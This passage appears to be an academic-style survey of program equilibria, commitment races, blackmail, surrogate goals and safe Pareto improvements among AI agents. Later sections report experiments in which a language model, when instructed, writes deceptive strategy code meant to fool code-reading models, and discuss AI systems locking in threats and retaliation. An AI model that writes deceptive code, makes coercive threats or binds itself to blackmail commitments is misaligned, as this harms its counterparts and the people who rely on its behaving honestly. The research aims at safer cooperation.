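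1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ has one. Combining this with what Ψ states gives a proof of C.
2. A proof of C would make both programs cooperate, so C would be true. Therefore, if Ψ has a proof, then C.
3. That is exactly what Ψ states, so steps 1 and 2 have proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ has a proof, C follows by step 2.

No opponent can exploit FairBot, meaning that FairBot never cooperates while its opponent defects. It cooperates only if it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and if PA proves only true statements, the opponent then does cooperate. Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium, because a player who switches to a program that defects will face a FairBot that defects too.

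Two versions of FairBot will cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, because FairBot doesn't need to recognise its own text. Barasz and colleagues show that the two can even use different axioms, as long as both can prove what some suitable common system proves. Extra spaces, which make two versions of Howard's program defect against each other, would make no difference to FairBot.

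FairBot's threat to defect is also easier to believe than the threats in the trust game, because a player with ordinary goals would defect anyway. Such a player can't credibly promise to cooperate without some commitment, which FairBot provides.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, although it could safely defect and get 3. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a fault and propose PrudentBot, which corrects it:

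*If I can prove that the other program will cooperate with me and that it will defect against DefectBot, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot. FairBot passes, but only if PrudentBot uses a slightly stronger set of axioms for this test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so PA can't prove that FairBot defects. PrudentBot therefore adds the axiom that PA is consistent when it checks how its opponent treats DefectBot.

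The table shows what each program does against each of the others and against a copy of itself. The last column gives each program's total payoff from these four games.

| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | 4 |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects | 6 |
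| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | 7 |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates | 8 |

To distinguish CooperateBot from FairBot, PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. If it checked only how its opponent treats PrudentBot, it would find proofs that both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues prove more generally that if a program acts only on proofs about how its opponent treats it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

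Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting a program that always cooperates, which may seem unkind, with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could have mutated and made the person much sicker but didn't, so it has technically cooperated, yet nobody thinks they owe it a favour in return. If the player cared about the other side's welfare, the payoffs would change and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch and colleagues add that PrudentBots might drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive.

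But no program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because an opponent can be written to punish any feature of a program. For example, Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot.

### When the search has to stop

FairBot as defined so far could not run on a computer, because no general method can decide whether a statement has a proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) limits FairBot to checking proofs of up to k characters. FairBot then defects if none of them proves that its opponent will cooperate with it.

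If k is too small for any useful proof, two such FairBots defect. Löb's theorem doesn't settle what happens when k is large, because it concerns proofs of any length, and a proof that exists might be too long. Critch proves a version of the theorem that takes proof length into account. Roughly, the proof has to include k, but writing down a number takes only about as many characters as it has digits. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, so for every k above some value, it fits and the two FairBots cooperate.

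The result also covers programs that are not FairBots, as long as each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other will cooperate. The limit must increase with the length of the other program. Any two programs that meet these conditions will cooperate if their limits are large enough. They will not cooperate with an opponent whose code is so tangled that there is no short proof it will cooperate, even if it would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it rewards programs for being easy to understand.

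Critch also answers the objection that a FairBot could do better by defecting at the last moment, when its output can no longer affect a computer in another room. As with M, Other can't change that decision without changing the program, and if the program printed "defect", Self's FairBot would have found no proof that the program cooperates.

The simplest search, which tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, would take far too long, because an alphabet of 50 characters gives about 10^170 strings of length 100 alone. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search, so two programs that both try the right proof first will cooperate within a fraction of a second. The programs are therefore practical only if programmers can guess what kind of proof will work, which again requires some agreement beforehand, though less than agreeing on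 an exact text. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that two FairBots with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer, and they left open whether a version of PrudentBot with a limited search exists.

If a program sometimes defects by accident, nobody can prove that it is certain to cooperate. Critch and colleagues describe a version of FairBot that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. With q at 95%, two copies both cooperate at least 90% of the time, whether or not their accidents tend to coincide. Each averages 1.95, the same as two copies of M with the same rate of accidents.

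### How the default can reverse the outcome

FairBot defects when it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues also consider CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"), which instead cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. CUPOD therefore never exploits an opponent, but two copies of it defect against each other if their proof-search limits are large enough.

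Two CUPODs defect against each other for the same reason that two FairBots cooperate. A proof that both programs defect would make both defect, and by Löb's theorem it follows that such a proof exists. The logician Raymond Smullyan told a story about a cure that works if and only if the patient believes in it, and argued by Löb's theorem that it was bound to work. Two CUPODs are like patients with an illness that makes them sick if and only if they believe they have it.

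Critch and colleagues find the same pattern in two programs that reason about the effect of their own choice. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation would imply its opponent's cooperation, and DIMCID defects if it can prove that its cooperation would imply its opponent's defection.

| Program | What it tries to prove | If it succeeds | If it fails | Two copies with large limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
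| FairBot | The opponent will cooperate | Cooperates | Defects | Both cooperate |
| CIMCIC | If I cooperate, the opponent will | Cooperates | Defects | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | The opponent will defect | Defects | Cooperates | Both defect |
| DIMCID | If I cooperate, the opponent will defect | Defects | Cooperates | Both defect |

With very small limits on proof length, every program in the table falls back on its default, so two FairBots defect and two CUPODs cooperate. With large enough limits, two FairBots cooperate and two CUPODs defect. If the limit were 10 characters, CUPOD would cooperate even with DefectBot, because it couldn't write out the proof that DefectBot defects. A billion characters would be more than enough for that proof.

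Critch and colleagues think that something similar could happen to institutions. Two companies might cooperate mainly because they know little about each other, with each ready to stop if it can predict that the other will let it down. If they then opened their records to each other, each might stop cooperating because it predicted that the other would. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that expect to become more transparent to adopt a rule like FairBot's before they do. The comparison is loose, since few companies have policies as exact as a program, but it suggests that transparency helps only if the default is right.

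An agent with a retaliation term resembles CUPOD in that it leaves others alone unless they wrong it. It avoids CUPOD's problem as long as it responds only to betrayals that have already happened. An agent that punished others for betrayals it had proved they would commit could have the same problem.

The outcomes of some pairings are unknown. Critch and colleagues conjecture that FairBot would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. Both programs are only a few lines long, which suggests how hard it can be to predict what more complicated programs would do to each other.

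### Simulating the opponent

It might seem simpler to run the other program and see what it does. If both players' programs do this, however, Self's program runs Other's, which runs Self's, which runs Other's, and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this problem in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) with the following program:

*With a small probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do whatever it does.*

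Suppose both players submit this program with ε at 0.1. Self's program cooperates immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates Other's program. The simulated program makes its own random draw and either cooperates or simulates Self's program, and so on. If the third program in this chain is the first to cooperate without running a simulation, the second copies it and cooperates, and then so does the first. The chain can end only with a program that cooperates, so both players always cooperate.

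The chain needs no simulations with probability 0.1, one with probability 0.9 × 0.1, two with probability 0.9² × 0.1, and so on. The average number of simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 for ε = 0.1. The chain reaches 50 simulations with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the probability that it never ends is zero.

To see when this is an equilibrium, suppose Self submits Oesterheld's program and Other submits a program that cooperates with it with probability p. Self's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With Howard's payoffs, Self's cooperation adds 2 to Other's payoff and Other's own defection adds 1, so on average Other gets

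2(ε + (1 − ε)p) + (1 − p) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If ε is below 1/2, this increases with p, so Other does best to cooperate every time. The limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 4 for exploiting a cooperator, which allow ε to be as high as 2/3.

A smaller ε gives better protection against defectors but requires more computing.

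| ε | Average simulations between two copies | What DefectBot gets against the program | What the program gets against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Unlike FairBot, this program can therefore be exploited occasionally, but the loss is small if ε is small. It also works against programs that nobody can prove anything about, such as a large neural network, which may be impossible to analyse but easy to run. The simulated program receives the same input as the real one, so it can't behave well only when it is being tested.

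Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Both are vulnerable to accidental defections. Suppose every program, real or simulated, has a 5% chance of defecting when it should have cooperated. An accidental defection anywhere in the chain of simulations is then copied all the way up, unless a program higher in the chain cooperates immediately instead of simulating. When ε, the chance of immediate cooperation, is 0.1, two copies cooperate only about 66% of the time, and each averages 1.66 instead of the 1.95 that two copies of M would get. Raising ε to 0.4 increases cooperation to 88% and the average to 1.88, but DefectBot would then get 1.76 against them, leaving little deterrent against defection.

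Oesterheld shows that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and his own simulating program all cooperate with one another. For example, if FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, either by chance or by copying. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would make FairBot cooperate, and the simulating program would then cooperate too, so Löb's theorem applies again.

Oesterheld's program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot needs a small change to accept a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot with a high enough probability. If ε is 0.1, PrudentBot can require a probability of 90% but not 95%. None of these programs cooperates with M.

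### Three or more players

Oesterheld's program might never stop running when there are more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that with three players, each program would have to simulate two others. With ε at 0.1, each simulation would start 1.8 new ones on average, so the tenth generation would contain about 357 simulations.

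A program could simulate just one other player, chosen at random, but then it may be unable to determine whom to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, all three players get 6 if everyone cooperates. If player 2 defects alone, it gets 11. Player 1 can reduce that to 8, which is still more than 6. To make the defection unprofitable, player 3 must defect too, which reduces player 2's payoff to 5. If player 1's program simulates player 3 and finds that it defects, the program can't determine whether player 3 is cheating or punishing player 2.

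Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many imaginary earlier rounds there have been. If there have been none, the program acts at once. Otherwise it simulates every player in each earlier round and responds to the whole history as it would in a repeated game. The simulations can't go deeper than the number of rounds, so they always end. The history also shows who defected first.

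With shared random numbers, such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player more than its minmax value. Without shared random numbers, the programs can support more outcomes than Oesterheld's original program but not all of those that Tennenholtz's text matching allows. In general, then, robustness reduces the range of outcomes that programs can support, though it does not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to players who have private information and whose programs decide when to reveal it.

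### Language models as readers and writers

According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament gave each program its opponent's source code, but analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament instead gave the programs a safe way to simulate their opponents.

Language models can read code without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well twelve models do this, using 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model was given a strategy's code and had to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers removed the comments from the code and, in harder versions, also replaced the revealing names.

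The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name was a meaningless string. Every model tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning did better with it; Mistral Small went from 40% to 80% on the original code. Strategies that made random choices were harder to predict. Predictions that are wrong 12% to 16% of the time are far from proof, and the task was easier than FairBot's because the opponent was always the same and never read any code.

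In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, each copy described a strategy in words, then turned it into code, which played ten rounds of a game. Before the next stage, each copy could read its opponent's previous program and see how the games had gone. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In the other, two players collect coins on a grid, and taking a coin of the other player's colour earns 1 point but takes 2 from that player. Each pairing played ten such contests.

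The model received one of three instructions. It was to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so using deception where that helped. The resulting programs differed a good deal:

- Those written under the honest instruction relied heavily on countermeasures and were the most likely to imitate their opponents.
- Those written under the deceptive instruction tried to exploit opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints.
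- Those told only to maximise their payoff mixed exploitation with defence.

Deceptive programs appeared when the instructions asked for them, but they didn't do substantially better than their opponents. A program's code may not show whether it was defensive or retaliatory, because defecting against an exploiter in the Prisoner's Dilemma both protects the player and hurts the exploiter. One model wrote all the programs, and other models might write different ones.

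Deceptive code can fool only a reader that makes mistakes. FairBot would ignore misleading names and comments because they don't change what is provable, but they might fool a language model that judges a program by its general appearance. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites the mixture of cooperative and deceptive programs as a reason for practical safeguards wherever commitments depend on reading code.

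Transparency alone may not be enough to produce cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment in which agents trained by trial and error could see each other's policies but didn't learn to cooperate. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* has more encouraging results for language models. Its players publish strategies that can depend on one another, and a language model carries out the conditions they have written. The paper reports that the same reasoning that leads to defection when the opponent's policy is hidden leads to conditional cooperation when the policy can be read. If that holds up, a model's defection in a single game may depend as much on what it could see as on how it reasons.

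## What happens when several agents can commit

A commitment that benefits one agent can leave both with nothing if the other makes the same one. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents that have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. If one of them changes its goals so that it would find any share below $80 unbearable, and the other can see this, the other will probably accept $20. But if both make this change, no division satisfies both, so neither gets anything.

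Suppose that two agents with ordinary goals would split the money equally. Self and Other each decide whether to adopt the $80 goal, with these results (Self's share comes first):

| | Other keeps ordinary goals | Other insists on $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Self keeps ordinary goals | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Self insists on $80 | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call a game with this pattern Chicken, after two drivers who race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Each agent does best to insist on $80 if the other doesn't, and to keep its ordinary goals if the other does. The game therefore has two lopsided equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one the agents will reach. It also has an equilibrium in which each agent, without knowing what the other has done, insists on $80 with a probability of 60%. Both then insist 36% of the time, and each gets $32 on average, compared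 with the $50 each would have got if neither had been able to change its goals.

### The race to commit first

If one agent could adopt the $80 goal first and prove that it had, it would get $80, because the other would then have to choose between $20 and nothing. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that the advantage of going first can push agents to commit before they have thought enough. His argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and will itself give in to credible threats unless it has a reputation to protect.

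Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to how much each agent knows about the other when it commits, not to clock time. If Other can predict that Self will check what Other has done before deciding, he can safely insist on $80. If he predicts that Self will insist on $80 without checking, he will settle for $20. Self may therefore prefer to commit without checking, even though knowing more would normally help it decide.

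If both agents do this, their commitments may clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, gives an example in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before either learns of the other's. Greater intelligence might not prevent such clashes. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that even arbitrarily capable agents may start from different beliefs and so make incompatible demands.

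Retaliation terms can clash even if neither agent wants more than its fair share. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that modify themselves to punish bullies heavily but define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same proportion of the most they could have gained. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

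The two standards can differ a good deal. Suppose Self and Other are dividing $100, but Other has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Self about $67 and Other about $33, which is two-thirds of the maximum for each. If Self follows the second standard and Other the first, Self will demand $67 and Other $50, and each will think the other is a bully.

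Kokotajlo argues that even if threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, and could prove it more easily than a person could. He isn't certain that the problem is big, though, and describes his claims as weakly held.

Conditional commitments would not end the race. Self could insist on $80 unless Other has also committed himself. In that case Self would accept whatever Other left, or split the money equally if Other was equally willing to back down. Self would then get $80 from an ordinary opponent, $50 from one with the same conditional demand and $20 from one that insists on $80 unconditionally. But the unconditional opponent would still get $80. If we replace "ordinary goals" in the table with this conditional demand, all the payoffs stay the same, and so does the incentive to commit unconditionally.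 The Center on Long-Term Risk makes a similar point: an agent may stick to an unconditional demand because it expects others to exploit a revocable one.

A compulsory waiting period would help the two AI systems that can't immediately verify each other's commitments. If no commitment became binding until both sides had seen it, neither could lock in a demand without knowing about the other's. But each would then want to convince the other that it wouldn't withdraw its demand when the period ended, and somebody would have to enforce the wait.

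*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally claimed that a superintelligent AI could resist this kind of pressure by not simulating others until it had committed. Its author found a potentially fatal flaw within days and now suggests only that the solution might stop a small overlap between two demands from escalating to disaster.

Agents could limit the damage from such an overlap by refusing only some of the time. If Self thinks Other deserves $33 and Other demands $50, Self can accept with a probability just below two-thirds. Other then gets slightly less than $33 on average, so he gains nothing by demanding more than Self considers fair. But they still reach agreement almost two-thirds of the time.

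### Blackmail and the refusal to pay

Blackmail works only if the victim believes that the blackmailer will carry out the threat if the victim refuses to pay, and won't if the victim pays. Miller and colleagues point out that a blackmailer with ordinary goals may fail to convince its victim of either. It could solve both problems by visibly changing its goals so that it wants to keep its word.

Suppose Other demands 40 from Self and threatens to harm it by 60 if it refuses. Carrying out the threat would lower Other's own payoff by 10, but a term in his utility function would make him do it anyway. The material payoffs, with Self's first, are as follows.

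| | Other makes no threat | Other makes the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Self pays if threatened | 0, 0 | −40, 40 |
| Self refuses to pay | 0, 0 | −60, −10 |

With ordinary goals, Self gives in, because losing 40 is better than losing 60. But Self can use the same device as Other. If it adds to its utility function a penalty of more than 20 for giving in, it will prefer to refuse. If Other sees this in time, he has no reason to make the threat. When he can't tell whether Self has the penalty, he expects to gain by threatening only if he thinks the probability of refusal is below 80%.

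The penalty has to be large because Other can threaten something worse. With a penalty of 25, Self would refuse if the threatened harm were 60 but give in if it were 100. In a story by Miller and colleagues, an AI system therefore gives itself "enormous disutility" from ever giving in to blackmail.

Self could instead adopt a goal that rewards revenge on blackmailers. If Self would inflict a harm of more than 40 on anyone who threatened it, Other would lose by making the threat even if Self paid him. Unlike a penalty for giving in, this goal would not require Self to hold out against the threatened harm. However, Self would have to know who the blackmailer was and be able to hurt him. Other might also use the same threat to deter revenge, so Self would have to want revenge enough to accept the threatened harm.

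Changing its goals could also protect an agent from threats that are almost certainly empty. In Pascal's mugging, somebody threatens a harm so vast that giving in seems worthwhile even if the harm has only a tiny chance of happening. Suppose a stranger threatens to destroy 10¹⁵ paperclips, and an agent that cares only about paperclips thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he can. The agent would expect to lose 1,000 paperclips by refusing, so it would give up almost that many to satisfy him. Miller and colleagues suggest that such an agent could learn to value revenge on muggers, or stop caring about the improbable events they threaten.

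If Other, a committed blackmailer, threatens Self, a committed refuser, Self loses 60 and Other loses 10. Other can avoid this by checking Self's goals before making the threat. But the two may have committed without knowing about each other, or Other may have committed to threatening everyone so that nobody gains by learning to refuse. Baumann warns in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that any change of goals that makes threats less profitable gives threateners a reason to punish agents for adopting it.

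An agent that refuses to give in to threats also has to recognise them, because if it treated every demand as blackmail, it couldn't make ordinary purchases. Miller and colleagues ask how blackmail differs from insisting on $80 out of $100, from reasonably asking for $50, and from a barista's refusal to hand over a latte for less than $3.95.

It might help to ask whether the other side would do the harmful thing even if doing so would not influence Self. A barista would keep an unsold coffee anyway, but a blackmailer gains nothing from the harm except a better chance of being paid. This test is hard to apply when motives are hidden. For example, a firm that says it will enter Self's market unless Self sells out may have planned to enter anyway. The test also doesn't settle whether the agent that insists on $80 is making a threat, since that agent only declines a deal. Baumann thinks it is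 quite difficult to tell threats from mutually beneficial trade.

### Surrogate goals

Baumann's proposal, surrogate goals, addresses cases where a threat fails and the threatener carries it out. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something it has no other reason to care about, so that others will threaten that instead of what it originally valued. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in 2017. In Baumann's example, Alice wants above all to stay alive, and she adopts a strong desire that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across should exist. A blackmailer who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere, and if she refuses and he makes it, she is still alive.

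In the blackmail game, suppose that making the sphere would lower Other's payoff by 10, as the original harm would, and that Self misjudges him and refuses 20% of the time. If Other threatens the original harm, Self loses 40 when it pays and 60 when it refuses, or 44 on average. If he threatens to make the sphere, Self still loses 40 when it pays but loses nothing by its original goals when it refuses, so its average loss is 32. Other gets 30 on average either way. Self still pays as often as before, so the surrogate goal prevents only the harm that would follow a refusal.

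Other gets the same from either threat, so he needs some small reason to choose the sphere. The sphere could be slightly easier to make, or Self could be slightly more willing to pay to prevent it.

Miller and colleagues describe a more ambitious version. An agent that wants paperclips expects to meet enemies, so it visibly changes its goals to make green paperclips extremely unpleasant to it. Enemies who want to hurt it then make green paperclips, which serves its original goal, whereas a platinum sphere would only be harmless. However, the changed agent would try to prevent green paperclips even when it had no enemies. Baumann suggests that a surrogate goal of this kind could stay inactive until somebody makes a threat, but he considers the approach particularly brittle.

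Even an ordinary surrogate goal has to meet several conditions. It should have little effect on what the agent does when nobody threatens it, which is why Baumann gives the sphere such an odd size. A blackmailer should not be able to threaten the original and surrogate goals at once, as he could if Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder. He should also be able to increase the surrogate threat, for example by making a bigger sphere. Otherwise, he might add a death threat to put more pressure on her. He also has to believe that she cares about the sphere. Once she cares, she has a reason to keep that secret, so Baumann advises announcing the change before making it.

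It is also hard to make surrogate threats exactly as attractive as the original ones. If spheres were too easy to make, Alice would invite more blackmail, but if they were too difficult, blackmailers would go on threatening her life. Advances in mining could shift the balance, and it may differ between blackmailers. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much utility he would lose by carrying out each threat. Suppose half of all blackmailers would lose 10 units of utility by killing Alice and the other half would lose 30, while any of them would lose 20 by making a sphere. The surrogate goal would then fail to protect her from the first half and would make blackmail more attractive to the second.

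The surrogate goal may not last either. Alice now dreads the sphere as she used to dread death, so she has a reason to adopt another surrogate goal to protect this one, or to stop caring about spheres. Yudkowsky independently proposed a similar idea and thought it failed for this reason. Baumann replies that Alice could also want to keep her new goals for their own sake. An agent that follows its best policy might not need new goals, because it could respond to threats about spheres as it would to threats against its life.

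Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to produce this behaviour in language models. In their main example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business unless the user leaves the market. In the surrogate threat, the rival would burn the $100 instead. The researchers wrote 101 scenarios with similar pairs of threats and tested whether a model would give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

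Explaining the idea in the prompt worked badly. Training a model to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones worked much better. A three-step procedure worked almost as well as training. The model checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as the corresponding ordinary one, and answers the rewritten message without seeing the original.

The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios where money might burn but nobody was threatening to burn it, the procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The researchers used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which could only give in or refuse. No threatener in the experiments could choose its threat, so they didn't test whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch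 to threatening it.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement changes how agents play a game so that, however they would have played it, none of them does worse than without the change. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the concept with an example in which two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert.

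| | If both countries raise armies | If neither does |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 (war) | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If only one country raises an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Both commissions will therefore raise armies, and war is possible. The countries would like to avoid it, but they can't predict what the commissions will do, so they don't know which peaceful settlements would be better for both of them than leaving the commissions to decide. They can still improve their prospects:

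1. Each country orders its commission not to raise an army, on condition that the other country gives the same order.
2. Each also tells its commission to treat the outcome in which both demand the desert as if it were worth −3, for example by setting its pay accordingly.
3. The commissions now face the same payoffs as they did with armies, so they should demand the desert in exactly the same cases.
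4. If both demand it, there is no war and each country gets 1 instead of −3. All the other outcomes are the same as before.

In one equilibrium of the original game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out in one case in 16. Each country gets 0.75 on average, and would get 1 with the new instructions. The countries can agree to these instructions without knowing how likely war is, because neither can end up worse off. But the instructions must be binding and visible to both sides, and the commissions must play two games with the same structure in the same way.

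Some games offer an improvement of this kind only if the players can make payments. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a version of Chicken in which each driver gets −9 if they crash, and the two drivers get a total of 6 in every other outcome. Suppose they first play the game on paper, agree not to crash in reality, and then pay each other whatever is needed to match the result on paper. If they crash on paper, they have to give up 24 between them to end up as badly off as in a real crash.

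The drivers can sell the right to receive this 24 to an outsider beforehand and split the price. If the outsider thinks each driver will refuse to swerve with probability 1/6, he should be willing to pay up to 2/3. Each driver could then gain 1/3 whatever happened. The outsider must have no influence on how the drivers play, and they must not learn the price until after they have played, because they might infer something about each other from it.

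*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) applies the idea to agents that can read each other's programs. In its example, two AI assistants, Self and Other, must agree on one of three meeting times. The first is worth 3 to Self and 1 to Other, the second is worth 1 to Self and 3 to Other, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different times, there is no meeting and both get 0. Each may insist on its favourite time because it expects the other to give way.

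DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation clause to each program. If the other program has one too, the program computes the outcome they would have reached without the clauses. If both clauses specify the same improvement on that outcome, the programs carry it out. Otherwise they keep the original outcome. Both clauses can specify the third time, which gives each side 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each will be willing to fall back at least as far as the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto optimal outcome. In this example, that payoff is 1, which is what a player gets by letting the other have its favourite time. But in the division of $100, it is 0, which the agents already get if they fail to agree. The guarantee is therefore useful only if conflict is worse than complete surrender, as a war may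 be.

### Conditional disclosure

Agents may also fight because one of them can't safely prove how strong it is. Suppose that Self and Other both claim $100, and that a war would cost each of them $10. Self is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance, and Other doesn't know which. A strong Self expects $70 from a war and a weak one expects $30. If Other offers $30, a weak Self accepts and Other keeps $70, but a strong Self fights and Other expects $10, so Other gets $40 on average. If Other offers $70, Self always accepts and Other keeps $30. Other therefore offers $30, and half the time there is a war.

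A strong Self could prevent the war by showing Other its battle plans. But if Other could use the plans to reduce Self's chance of winning to 50%, Self would expect only 40 from a war. Other would have no reason to offer more, so Self keeps the plans secret.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* deals with problems of this kind by letting programs reveal private information on certain conditions. Here, Self's program could show the plans only to a program that is bound to offer 75 if the plans prove that Self is strong. A strong Self would then get 75 instead of 70, and Other would keep 25 instead of 10. Other would have to be able to check that the plans were genuine, and Self would have to be sure that Other's program couldn't pass them to Other's generals. A weak Self would not benefit, because Other would infer that it was weak from its failure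 to show plans.

### Why an agent might refuse a remedy

An agent may refuse a remedy that would benefit everyone because it fears that others will demand more once conflict is less harmful. Suppose one of the two countries secretly tells its commission that nothing bad will happen if both demand the desert. Without armies, this commission does best to demand it every time. If the other commission still demands it only a quarter of the time, the dishonest country gets 1.75 on average and the honest one gets 0.25. The honest country would have got 0.75 by refusing the remedy.

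The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore considers requiring each agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other had refused the remedy. This is hard to verify because it depends on what an agent would have done in a situation that never arose. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. Such commitments would be harder to break in secret than instructions to a commission.

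Opponents that reject a remedy might also bargain harder against agents that accept it. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain this won't happen. They argue that nobody has a reason to treat a program differently because of a clause that isn't used against them. The assumption seems less safe if opponents know only roughly how an agent makes decisions, since they might see its willingness to renegotiate as weakness.

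Agents may also prefer different remedies, which gives them a new disagreement to bargain over. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on randomly generated games. Payments made improvements considerably more common but tended to make it harder for the players to agree on one, because payments can shift gains from one player to the other.

An agent that prefers a remedy to its default strategy may still prefer a third strategy to both. A surrogate goal reduced Self's average loss to blackmail from 44 to 32, but a visible commitment never to pay would reduce the loss to 0 if the commitment stopped the threats. Oesterheld describes this as a gap in the theoretical case for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal first and considering tougher measures afterwards, so that any punishment for those measures would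 fall on the surrogate goal.

The order also affects how careful the agent is about refusing to pay. If it has already adopted the surrogate goal and dreads the sphere, it will be as careful as it was when its life was at stake. But if it commits to refusing first, knowing that it will adopt the surrogate goal later, it risks nothing that it cares about at the time, so others have good reason not to cooperate with the surrogate goal.

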